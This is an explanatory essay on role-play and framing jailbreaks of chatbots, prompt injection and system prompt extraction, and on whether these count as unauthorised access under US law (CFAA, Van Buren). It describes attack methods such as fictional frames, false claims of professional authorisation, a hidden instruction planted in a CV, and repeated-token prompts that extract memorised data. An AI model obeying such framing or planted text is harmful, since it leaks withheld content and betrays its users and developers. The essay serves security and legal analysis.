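# Role-play and framing attacks on AI models, and whether they are unauthorised access

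## What restricts a chatbot's answers, and how role-play and framing change them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to give an answer its developer meant it to withhold. The term comes from mobile phones, which owners "jailbreak" to install software the manufacturer does not allow. Many jailbreaks of chatbots take no technical skill. The user sets the request inside a story, asks the model to speak as a character, or claims a profession that would make the request legitimate. These role-play or framing attacks change the apparent context of a request but leave what the user is asking for much the same.

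People often say that a user who jailbreaks a model has bypassed its restrictions. In the older computer security sense of the word, an intruder bypasses a login page by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw, then reads files that were closed to outsiders. In both cases someone obtains what a company tried to withhold, so some lawyers have asked whether a jailbreak is a computer crime.

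Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cutting insult to send to a manager, and the chatbot declines and offers to draft a polite complaint. The user then asks for a scene in a novel in which an exhausted waiter tells the head cook what he thinks of him. The chatbot writes the scene, and the waiter's speech includes an insult that the user could send to the manager. The user has changed only the wording of the request, and has not switched accounts, entered any new part of the company's computers or read anyone's files.

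### The path of a message

A commercial chatbot consists of a large language model, which writes the text, and several other programs around it. The request for the waiter's scene goes first to ordinary account software. The user has logged in with a password. If another company has built its own product on the model, that company's software instead sends an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer. The account software checks this credential against its records, looks up which models the customer may use and how many requests they may send, and accepts or rejects the message without examining its content.

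The text then goes through an input filter, which the model's developer sets. This is usually a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. It scores how closely the message resembles, say, a request for help with a cyberattack, and the software blocks the message if the score is above a limit the developer chose. Next, the software places the system prompt before the user's words. The system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever built the product, such as the developer for its own app or a bank for its assistant. The main model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one run of text and writes a reply, which may be a refusal. An output filter, also set by the developer, checks the reply and can cut it off before it reaches the screen. Not every product has all of these layers.

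Only the account software checks who is asking. The filters and the model respond to content, so they treat the same words in much the same way whoever typed them, unless the developer has tied a filter's settings to the account.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies different restrictions to different users of the same underlying model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two products have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Fable is open to everyone, and its filters block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes those filters for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The same weights also run inside Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and is available to every enterprise customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and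 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November successors, with separate verification programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity. A Fable user may get an answer past the filters with a clever story, but no prompt can give a Fable account access to Mythos.

Most of the restrictions on a chatbot's answers disappear when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own machine without an account, write their own system prompt, and choose whether to install a filter. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them.

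### How developers train a refusal

A language model starts out with no tendency to refuse anything. In the first stage of training the developer has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and the resulting model will continue almost any text it receives. What it computes is a probability for each possible next token:

p(next token | system prompt, conversation so far)

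It writes a reply by drawing one token after another from these probabilities.

The model learns to refuse in later stages of training. The developer collects example conversations, some in which a good assistant helps and some in which it declines, and trains the model to reproduce them. The model then writes several replies to the same request, and people, or another model working from written principles, mark which is better. Training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Graders prefer a refusal when the request is for help poisoning a relative, but an answer when a parent asks which cleaning products to keep away from a toddler. They mark down needless refusals because a model that declines everything near a sensitive subject is of little use.

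The result is a tendency to refuse, spread over billions of numbers. No file in the model lists the forbidden subjects, so engineers cannot look up everything it will refuse. Because the reply involves chance, the model can refuse a message on one attempt and answer the same message on the next. In the expression above, the only information to the right of the bar about who is at the keyboard is what the system prompt or the conversation states.

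The system prompt is also text that the model has been trained to give weight to, and no separate program enforces it. Even so, when Anthropic tested its September 2026 model on the company's own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A user's text can likewise influence the model, making it handle such requests less safely.

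### Why a story or a role changes the answer

Developers want refusals to depend on context. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller calls for one reply in a hospital's internal tool and a very different one after several messages about despair. A model that ignored the surrounding text would get one of these cases badly wrong. A trained model's replies shift roughly as if it were estimating what kind of request it has received and what the graders would have preferred, though it need not calculate this explicitly.

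Some invented figures show why a frame can change the estimate so much. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask for something directly, 30 intend to do harm with it, while of every 100 who ask for it inside a novel, only 3 do. Training that rewards help and penalises harm will then push the model towards refusing the direct request and answering the fictional one, which is the right behaviour on those figures. But a fictional frame is easy to fake. Once people who mean harm learn to use one, their share of the fictional requests rises towards 30 in 100, while the model keeps responding as it was trained to. The developer can add training examples in which the right response to a story is a refusal, but the model will then also refuse some novelists who mean no harm.

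Fiction, roles and claimed purposes affect the model in somewhat different ways. The model learned from a great deal of fiction, in which characters routinely say things that a helpful assistant would not. A request for a villain's speech therefore makes villainous sentences more probable, which is what an honest writer needs. Developers train refusals mostly in conversations where the model speaks as an assistant, so it may refuse less reliably when a prompt has it speak as somebody else. Training also rewards following the user's instructions, and this can conflict with refusing when the user has told the model to stay in character. A user can also build up the frame gradually, because each message in a long conversation becomes part of the context for the next. This is one reason why developers test whole conversations as well as single requests.

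Claiming a profession or permission directly changes a request's apparent purpose. Penetration testers, who attack computer systems at the owner's request, ask questions that would look criminal from anyone else, and the model cannot check who is asking. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models. In its verification programmes for Mythos, Anthropic avoids this problem by checking who biologists and security testers are before it relaxes the filters, rather than relying on a claim in the prompt.

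Framing is less effective against output filters, because they can judge a reply by its content and ignore the reason for it. Working instructions for a weapon are just as usable when a fictional character speaks them. Filtering by content works well for subjects in which an answer is dangerous whoever receives it, but poorly when the same answer helps both attackers and defenders. A filter is usually a trained model too. It can block harmless replies or let harmful ones through, and its developer has to choose which kind of error to prefer. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. They block less of it than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. As an exception, Anthropic allows users at every access level to have Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.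 Company policy determines what is blocked, and it can change from one release to the next.

### Attacks that share a name

Jailbreaks are one of several ways to make a model depart from its instructions with text alone. Four of these methods come up repeatedly in legal and security writing.

| Attack | Who writes the text | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model gives an answer its developer meant it to withhold |
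| Direct prompt injection | The user | The model follows the user's instructions against the developer's, as when a shop's parcel-tracking assistant writes a history essay |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, in a web page, e-mail or document that the model reads | The model follows the third party's instructions against those of its user or developer |
| System prompt extraction | The user | The model prints the hidden instructions that the product's builder wrote |

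The categories overlap. Giving the model a role in which it disregards its system prompt is a direct prompt injection, and it is also a jailbreak if the model then gives a forbidden answer. But the attacks differ in who is harmed and what the attacker obtains. In an indirect injection the victim is often the user, which matters most when the model is an agent that can send e-mail or open files on the user's behalf. System prompt extraction yields existing text that a company kept hidden on its computers, whereas an ordinary jailbreak yields new text that the model generates.

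Legal writers often call all of this prompt injection. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, uses the term for prompts that "bypass hard-coded content generation restrictions", which makes it a synonym for jailbreak. The article's worked example is a string of letters and symbols that researchers added to the end of a request, with no story or role involved. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, examine "different types of prompt injection attacks" together under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States federal law against computer intrusion. A conclusion about prompt injection in general may therefore hold only for the kind of attack its author had in mind. Kilovaty's term "hard-coded" fits a keyword blocklist and, loosely, the fixed threshold of a filter, but not a trained refusal. Whether a refusal can count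 as an access control at all is a separate question.

### How well the restrictions hold

Testers measure robustness in two main ways. They can send the model a standard set of harmful requests and count the bad replies, which makes it easy to compare models. Or they can hire skilled attackers, a practice known as red-teaming, and record how long the defences last.

Anthropic ran its standard tests on Mythos 5.1, the version without Fable's additional safeguards, so the results mostly reflect the model's trained refusals. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Over whole conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, but on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection it was the most robust model Anthropic had produced. A model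 that resists one kind of attack evidently need not resist others, and a more capable model can be slightly worse at refusing.

The best long-run evidence on skilled attackers comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models from many developers. Its red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes these as methods that repeatedly get past a model's safeguards, so that a user can complete a harmful project that needs many exchanges, rather than just get a single toxic remark. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), breaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another released six months apart. Davies says the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. That is a 42-fold increase, so the two sources probably describe the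 same comparison.

The 40-fold gain is large, but it concerns only two models and the categories of malicious request for which the best-defended models have their strongest safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the official summary of the findings, adds that protection still varies from company to company. In two years of testing, the AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. It reported separately that its biosecurity exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Seven hours is one working day for an expert, and an expert who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

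Models do not become robust simply by becoming more capable. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between capability benchmark scores and resistance to jailbreaks, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. Davies attributes improved resistance to engineering investment in safeguards.

Filters have taken a good part of that investment. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned to service in July 2026, Fable 5 had a new classifier aimed at a particular jailbreak technique that had prompted United States export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is strong protection against a single attempt, but if one attempt in a hundred succeeded and attempts were independent, a person who tried a hundred times would have a 63%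 chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and a company can easily notice a hundred blocked messages from one account. The 99% figure also covers only the known technique, and attackers can look for others.

The number of successful jailbreaks depends on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with prompts alone soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less serious ones, and it is Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

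On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers it uses to filter misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The pause is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that customers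 kept their access to the existing models, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

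## How an access control differs from a trained refusal

A login page and a trained refusal can both stop a person from getting something, but security engineers count only the login page as an access control. An access control is a mechanism that checks who is asking and what they are permitted to reach, and blocks everything else. The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, similarly defines access control as the process of granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information.

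### Authentication, authorisation and enforcement

Suppose a customer of a gas supplier wants to see last month's bill on the supplier's website. The site first has to establish who the customer is, which engineers call authentication. It compares the password with its records and gives the customer's browser a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request. Authorisation settles what that customer may do. Here the supplier's rule is that the holder of account 2051 may read the bills for account 2051 and no others. Enforcement is the job of the program that applies the rule. It fetches the bill if the account numbers match and returns an error if they do not. The whole decision fits on one line:

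allow the request if (person, action, item) is on the list of permissions

Engineers want an access control to check every request, a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named "complete mediation" in 1975. If the gas supplier's site checks the account number on the menu page but not on the page that displays a bill, a customer can read other people's bills by changing a number in the web address. Engineers also want arguments to have no effect on the control's decisions. A customer may have an excellent reason for wanting a neighbour's bill, but the program cannot take that reason into account. Finally, the decision should depend on identity and permission, not on the wording of the request. The hundredth request for the neighbour's bill fails just as the first did, until somebody at the supplier changes the permissions.

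Real access controls are messier than this. Many hospitals let a doctor open the record of someone else's patient in an emergency by typing a reason. The software accepts almost any reason, so in a sense the doctor can talk their way in. But the software only asks for a reason once someone has logged in as a doctor, and it keeps the reason for an auditor to read later.

Access controls often fail too. A thief with a customer's password can see the customer's bill, because the site checks the password but cannot tell who typed it. The failure rate therefore cannot be what separates an access control from a refusal. A refusal that withstood every known jailbreak would still be a response to text, and a login page so badly built that anyone can get around it is still an access control.

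### Refusals, system prompts and filters against the same requirements

The probability of a trained refusal depends only on the text the model receives, so the user's identity matters only as far as the text mentions it. No separate check has to succeed before the model answers. The model checks every request only in the loose sense that training influences every reply. Trained refusals are also open to argument by design, since developers want a nurse's explanation to change the reply. A trained refusal therefore fails the requirements on argument and identity, and meets the one on checking every request only in that loose sense.

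OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software risks, including one for applications built on language models. In the 2025 edition of that list, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that training a behaviour into a model can be effective but does not guarantee that the model will always keep to it.

An instruction in the system prompt looks more like a rule, and some developers write permissions there. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states that a customer may move $5,000 a day and borrow $10,000 in total. If the payment system applies its own limit, a customer who convinces the chatbot that the limit is $50,000 will get an error when the chatbot attempts the transfer. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, the transfer could go through. OWASP says that developers should not use a system prompt as a security control, and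 that permission checks must happen outside the model "in a deterministic, auditable manner". A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same request under the same permissions.

Filters are harder to classify. Ordinary code enforces the check by sending every message through the filter, and the user can't make the software skip that step by persuading the main model. OWASP prefers using an independent system to inspect the model's output over relying on instructions in a system prompt. But a filter decides by scoring the text, and although no argument can move the limit on that score, different wording can lower the score itself. Filters that look for forbidden phrases are the clearest example. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against relying on them because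 an attacker can rephrase a message in endless ways. A trained classifier copes better with rephrasing, but it is a language model or something close to one, with the same kind of weakness. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to the current list by the security training company HackerDNA, describes a model that polices another model as "just another model that can be talked around".

Most filters also ignore who is asking, though Anthropic relaxes its own for people it has vetted. The account check that determines which filter settings apply is a true access control, and a person who got the looser settings without vetting would have bypassed it. A user of the public model who words a request so that the strict filter misses it has not changed any settings, and their next message goes through the same filter. But that user may now have an answer that Anthropic meant only for vetted biologists.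 The best argument for calling a filter an access control is that the company has decided who may have which answers and uses the filter to enforce that decision.

Security engineers have used similar tools for years and treat them as distinct from permissions. A web application firewall scans requests to a website for patterns typical of attacks. Data loss prevention software scans outgoing e-mail for sensitive data such as card numbers. An employee who spells out a card number in words to get it past the e-mail scanner has evaded a security control and probably broken company policy, but already had access to the number.

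The parallel is imperfect because a chatbot's user does not have the answer beforehand. Suppose a hospital let all its staff search every patient's record and relied on a scanner to black out the names. A clerk who phrased a search so that the scanner missed the names would learn stored information that the hospital meant to keep from clerks. The scanner would be a poor substitute for an access control. A chatbot's filter usually limits use of the model's ability to write new answers, not access to anyone's stored records, so it is better described as content inspection with real enforcement. If the provider notices a string of blocked messages and closes the account, the closure is an access control, and a user who returns under a false name has bypassed it.

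### What the security bodies call prompt injection

Older kinds of attack offer ways to think about jailbreaks, but the official definitions give little help in choosing among them. The current edition of OWASP's list, published in August (OWASP, 2026), defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate or malicious user that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The scope has grown. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description was fairly narrow and closely tied to jailbreaks, while the 2025 version separated direct from indirect injection more clearly. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025) complains that people use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and quotes the 2025 version, which calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection".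 IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them "two distinct techniques", each of which can help with the other.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's position. It groups jailbreaks with other attacks by a system's own user and puts indirect prompt injection in a separate category. This is useful for questions about access because it separates people using their own accounts from people acting through someone else's.

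OWASP's broad wording suits a list of things that developers should prepare for. Read literally, though, it also covers an honest novelist whose battle scene leads a model to write more gore than its developer wanted. Because the definition includes both permitted and hostile use, meeting it does not establish that anyone got past an access control.

### SQL injection

A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command in SQL, the language that most programs use to query a database. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the search term, followed by a command of their own, the database runs that command too, which may expose or alter everything it holds. The visitor has used a form that was open to everyone, much as a jailbreaker uses the chat box, and got a result that the builders did not intend. Some legal writers rely on this similarity to argue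 that a jailbreak is unauthorised access.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, considers the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous because it leads people to expect a fix that does not exist. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases can handle commands and data separately. The website sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that gap, so the database cannot treat the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model does not separate commands from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can reduce the risk by marking some passages as data or by training the model to prioritise instructions outside those passages. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly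 as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protecting them. Safer defaults came only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

David C is writing about applications that mix a developer's instructions with content from outsiders, and the comparison with SQL injection is even weaker for an ordinary jailbreak. SQL injection works because the database runs text from a search form as a command when it should handle it as data. A chat box is meant to take instructions, so a user who asks for a scene in a novel is using it as intended, and the only dispute is whether the model should have followed the instruction. An injected SQL command also typically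 returns records already in the database, whereas a jailbroken chatbot usually composes something new.

### Social engineering

In social engineering, the attacker manipulates a person instead of a machine. For example, someone phones a company's helpdesk, claims to be an employee locked out before an important meeting, and persuades the clerk to reset a password. In some ways, a framing attack is more like this than like SQL injection. The caller and the jailbreaker both use a plausible story and don't need a flaw in any program. The usual remedy for both attacks is better training.

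A caller who impersonates an employee and persuades a helpdesk clerk to reset a password gets past an access control, because the new password opens an account that was closed to them. A chatbot with no tools can give the user only text. The clerk can also check the caller's identity by hanging up and calling the employee back on a known number, while a model in an ordinary chat has no independent way to verify a claimed profession.

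It is also much easier to keep trying against a model. A clerk who has just turned down one desperate caller will be suspicious of the next, but a model starts each new conversation afresh unless the product carries information over. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike on how attackers handle refusals from older open models: "you can just start a new session and try, try again".

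A framing attack also may not always involve deception. Someone who falsely claims to be a doctor is lying, but someone who asks for a villain's speech in a story is openly asking for fiction, and may even be writing a story. That user has said nothing false, even if the model then produces something its developer wanted to withhold. It is also doubtful that there is anything to deceive, since, as David C points out, a model does not understand text in the way a person does.

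### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem "the confused deputy" in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, had permission to write to a protected folder where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held the computer's billing records. A user with no right to change those records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler was the deputy, and it used its own authority to do something the user had no authority to do. The folder's access control worked as designed, because it checked only the compiler's permissions, which were valid, and not the user's.

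David C prefers this comparison and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program act with the requester's permissions. With a language model, they cannot reliably tell whose request it is acting on, because text from different people reaches it as one stream. David C therefore advises limiting the damage, and repeats a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads e-mail from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

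The 2026 OWASP list contains much the same advice. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, developers should assume that the model's "instruction boundary" will eventually be bypassed, and should restrict what the model can do. Security professionals therefore use "bypass" for a boundary that, according to David C, the model does not enforce, so the word alone is not evidence that an access control was present.

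The confused-deputy comparison requires a deputy with permissions that the attacker lacks. It fits an assistant connected to a customer database or a mailbox, but it fits a plain chatbot poorly because the model has no files to open or money to move. The user already has permission to have the chatbot produce text, even if the user could not write the withheld answer without it.

### Six test cases

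The cases below apply these distinctions. The verdicts concern only the mechanism, and the law may draw its lines elsewhere.

| Case | What the person does | Technical verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Uses a stolen API key | Gets past authentication |
| B | Registers with another person's professional credentials | Gets past the identity check on which authorisation depends |
| C | Logs in properly and uses a fictional frame to get a withheld answer | Gets past no access control |
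| D | Logs in properly and coaxes out the system prompt | Gets past no access control, but obtains text that the builder hid |
| E | Logs in properly and gets another customer's records through the assistant | Crosses a permission boundary by way of the assistant |
| F | Plants text that another person's assistant obeys | Borrows the victim's permissions, if the assistant uses them |

In Case A, a thief uses a stolen API key. The account software recognises the key and lets in whoever holds it, so the thief gets in without persuading the model of anything. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a tool that runs on stolen keys, which the security company Bitsight found on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. An AI agent then searches the targets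 for weaknesses while the owners of the keys pay. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

Pogorelec writes that the set-up also sidesteps the providers' safety training, but the stolen key cannot be the reason, because it gives the thief access to the same trained model that paying customers use. The tool must also present its requests in a way that the model accepts, or make requests that the model would not refuse anyway. Conversely, some forum members download open models and remove the refusals themselves, which requires no stolen key and bypasses no login.

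The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, describes a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. It attributes their low cost partly to "illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, and Johnson both report. Illegal reselling need not involve stolen keys, however, and neither article explains how the resellers got their access. A low price doesn't prove that access was stolen either. One reseller in Bitsight's study offered the Chinese model GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 21 times less than the official price of $1.12. Stolen access could explain the difference, but GLM is an open model that a reseller can run on its own machines. The verdict for case A applies to a reseller's customer only if the access comes through a stolen key or someone else's account.

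**Case B.** The applicant uses a real biologist's name and licence to join a programme that unlocks a less restricted model, then logs in normally with their own password. The lie got them past an access control when the provider was deciding what the account could do, and it changed the provider's list of permissions. A user who types the same lie into a chat with the public model only influences the model's response. The model may give a fuller answer, but the account's permissions stay the same, and a new conversation starts without the lie.

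**Case C.** The user has an account that includes use of this model, and the software has checked both the account and that permission. The fictional frame changes the probability of a refusal and perhaps a filter's score. If the product has a filter, the user has evaded a security control, which goes further than persuading a model but doesn't change any permissions.

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, so a prompt can extract existing text, possibly including private details. HackerDNA cites an attack from November 2023 in which prompts built on repeated tokens made OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo print more than 10,000 distinct memorised examples, for roughly $200 in fees. This still does not bypass an access control, because the developer had put the text into a model that every customer could query, with no permission check between the user and the text. The harm to people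 whose details are exposed can still be serious.

**Case D.** System prompt extraction comes closer to taking something, since the text already exists and the builder hid it. But the software gives that text to a model that the user can question, and only training and perhaps a filter stop the model from revealing it. OWASP says the system prompt "should not be considered a secret". Its 2026 list renames the risk "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to other material, such as descriptions of the tools a model can use. SecureFlag, a security training company, summarises the current advice as designing on the assumption that users can discover all of this material.

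If a builder has left a database password in the system prompt, reading the password is still case D, but using it to enter the database is case A with a different credential.

**Case E.** How the product is built matters most here. Suppose the gas supplier adds an assistant to its website. In a sound design, the assistant fetches bills with the logged-in customer's own permissions, so a request for the neighbour's bill fails at the database however the customer words it. In a poor design, the assistant uses a single service account that can read every bill, and only an instruction in the system prompt limits customers to their own. The database checks the assistant's permission, not the customer's, so a customer who talks the model out of that instruction receives a bill they have no permission to see. This is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler. It differs from case C because the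 bill existed, belonged to someone else, and was off limits to this customer under a rule about who may see it.

Such leaks can happen without persuasion. Many assistants search a store of documents for passages similar to the question before they reply. HackerDNA notes that the search often covers every customer's documents, and that the application applies its access control only afterwards. The number of results, their similarity scores and the search time can then reveal something about other customers' documents, even if the assistant never displays one. A customer who uses these signals is exploiting a gap in complete mediation, like the gas supplier's unchecked bill page.

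In Case F, the attacker may have no account. If the assistant reads text the attacker planted and then forwards the victim's private messages, it passes every check because the mailbox accepts requests from the victim's own assistant. The attacker has used the victim's permissions without holding any credential.

Planted text can also succeed without giving the attacker access to anything. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in theirs telling the model to approve it. If the trick works, the candidate gets an interview, but they have seen no one's data and used no one's mailbox, and they were entitled to send a CV. They have cheated the recruiter by corrupting a decision, but on the technical question they are closer to the user in case C than to the thief of the e-mails.

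## What United States law means by unauthorised access

A court judging those six cases would begin with the wording of a statute, most likely the CFAA. Congress enacted the first version in 1984. The act now contains several offences, including separate ones for damaging a computer. The broadest is section 1030(a)(2)(C), which, in the official text on govinfo, applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby gets information from a protected computer.

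### The elements of the offence

The person must intentionally access a computer, so someone who lands in a stranger's account because of a website's error has not committed the offence. The access must also be without authorisation, or exceed it. The person must obtain information, and reading a page on the screen is enough. Finally, the computer must be "protected", which means that it is involved in interstate or foreign commerce, whatever its security. This includes practically every computer connected to the internet.

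Almost any use of an online service is intentional and yields information from such a computer, so most disputes are about authorisation. Congress did not define "without authorization", but it defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Orin Kerr calls this definition circular because the reader must still work out what the person was entitled to. Kerr, a Stanford law professor and former Justice Department computer-crime lawyer, is cited throughout the debate.

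A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for financial gain, wanted to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. Victims can also sue. In *CDK Global, LLC v. Tekion Corp* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of California listed the elements and added a fifth for private lawsuits, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Courts have to read the statute the same way in civil and criminal cases, so lawsuits between rival companies have shaped much of the criminal law's meaning.

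### Restrictions in code, in contracts and in custom

Access to information on a computer can be restricted by code, by contract or by custom. If a university library puts some of its digitised letters behind a password because a donor wants them sealed, that is a restriction in code. If the library's terms of use let readers consult the other letters for scholarship only, that is a restriction by contract, and the software will still display those letters to a reader who wants gossip. Custom applies when a reader leaves a terminal unlocked to fetch a coffee. Everybody understands that the next person should not read the e-mail on the screen, although no password or written rule prevents it.

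Almost everyone agrees that a stranger who guesses the password to the sealed letters has broken the law. But courts disagreed for about twenty years over whether it is also illegal to break a rule like the one about scholarship.

### Rules about purpose: *Nosal I* and *Van Buren*

David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and persuaded several colleagues who still worked there to help him set up a competitor. They logged in with their own passwords, downloaded names and contact details from the firm's confidential database, and passed them to him. The firm let them use the database but forbade them to disclose its contents. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorised access.

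In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Nosal on those charges in a decision known as *Nosal I*. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that the phrase covers restrictions on access to information, not on its use. He reasoned that otherwise employees could commit a federal crime by breaking a workplace computer policy, for example by playing sudoku at work. Kozinski also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

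Other appeals courts were split. According to Ohm in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, the Second and Fourth Circuits agreed with the Ninth, while the Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh took the opposite view. The Supreme Court resolved the split in June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*.

A man offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, money to look up a number plate in a police database and find out whether its owner was an undercover officer. The plate was fictitious, and the man was working with investigators who were testing Van Buren. Van Buren ran the search from a valid login, though he knew from his training that officers could use the database only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access.

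The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. The dispute was largely about the word "so" in the definition. The government took "entitled so to obtain" to mean entitled to obtain the information in those circumstances and for that purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, held that "so" must refer to something the sentence has already stated, which is obtaining the information through a computer that the person has permission to use. A worker who is allowed to open folder Y but not folder X therefore commits no violation by opening Y for a bad reason, but does commit one by opening X, even for a good reason. Barrett added that the government's reading would make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

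This is the gates-up-or-down test. Barrett wrote that a person "either can or cannot access a computer system", and the same goes for each area inside it. Ohm takes this reasoning to rule out limits based on circumstances as well as purpose, so that an owner who lets someone into a folder can't use the CFAA to control how or why they use the folder.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that permission often depends on purpose. A valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Property law generally works this way, but the majority was interpreting a definition that concerns which information a person may obtain, and found no limits based on purpose in it. Van Buren's conduct could still be illegal for other reasons. Goldman, in *Do We Even Need the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act (CFAA)?*, writes that Van Buren's main offences were accepting a bribe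 and disclosing private information, and that the computer hardly mattered.

### Passwords, policies and letters

Two footnotes in *Van Buren* seem to be in tension over what can close a gate. In footnote 8, the majority declined to decide whether only "technological (or 'code-based') limitations" count, or whether contracts and policies can count too. In footnote 9, it noted that the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords assumes a particular kind of authorisation, namely authentication, in which a user's credentials let them past a gate.

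Footnote 8 puzzled Kerr at first, because the Court had just refused to let a workplace policy decide the case. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021) concludes that the justices settled on the right question and left lower courts to work out what counts as a closed gate. Ohm has a simpler explanation. The police department's policy limited the purposes for which Van Buren could search, and that limit would have failed in any form. A policy that barred him from a particular database would raise the question that the Court left open. Ohm still doubts that such a ban would work if a company buried it in paragraph seventeen of its terms of service, because a closed gate, unlike a buried term, is visible from a distance.

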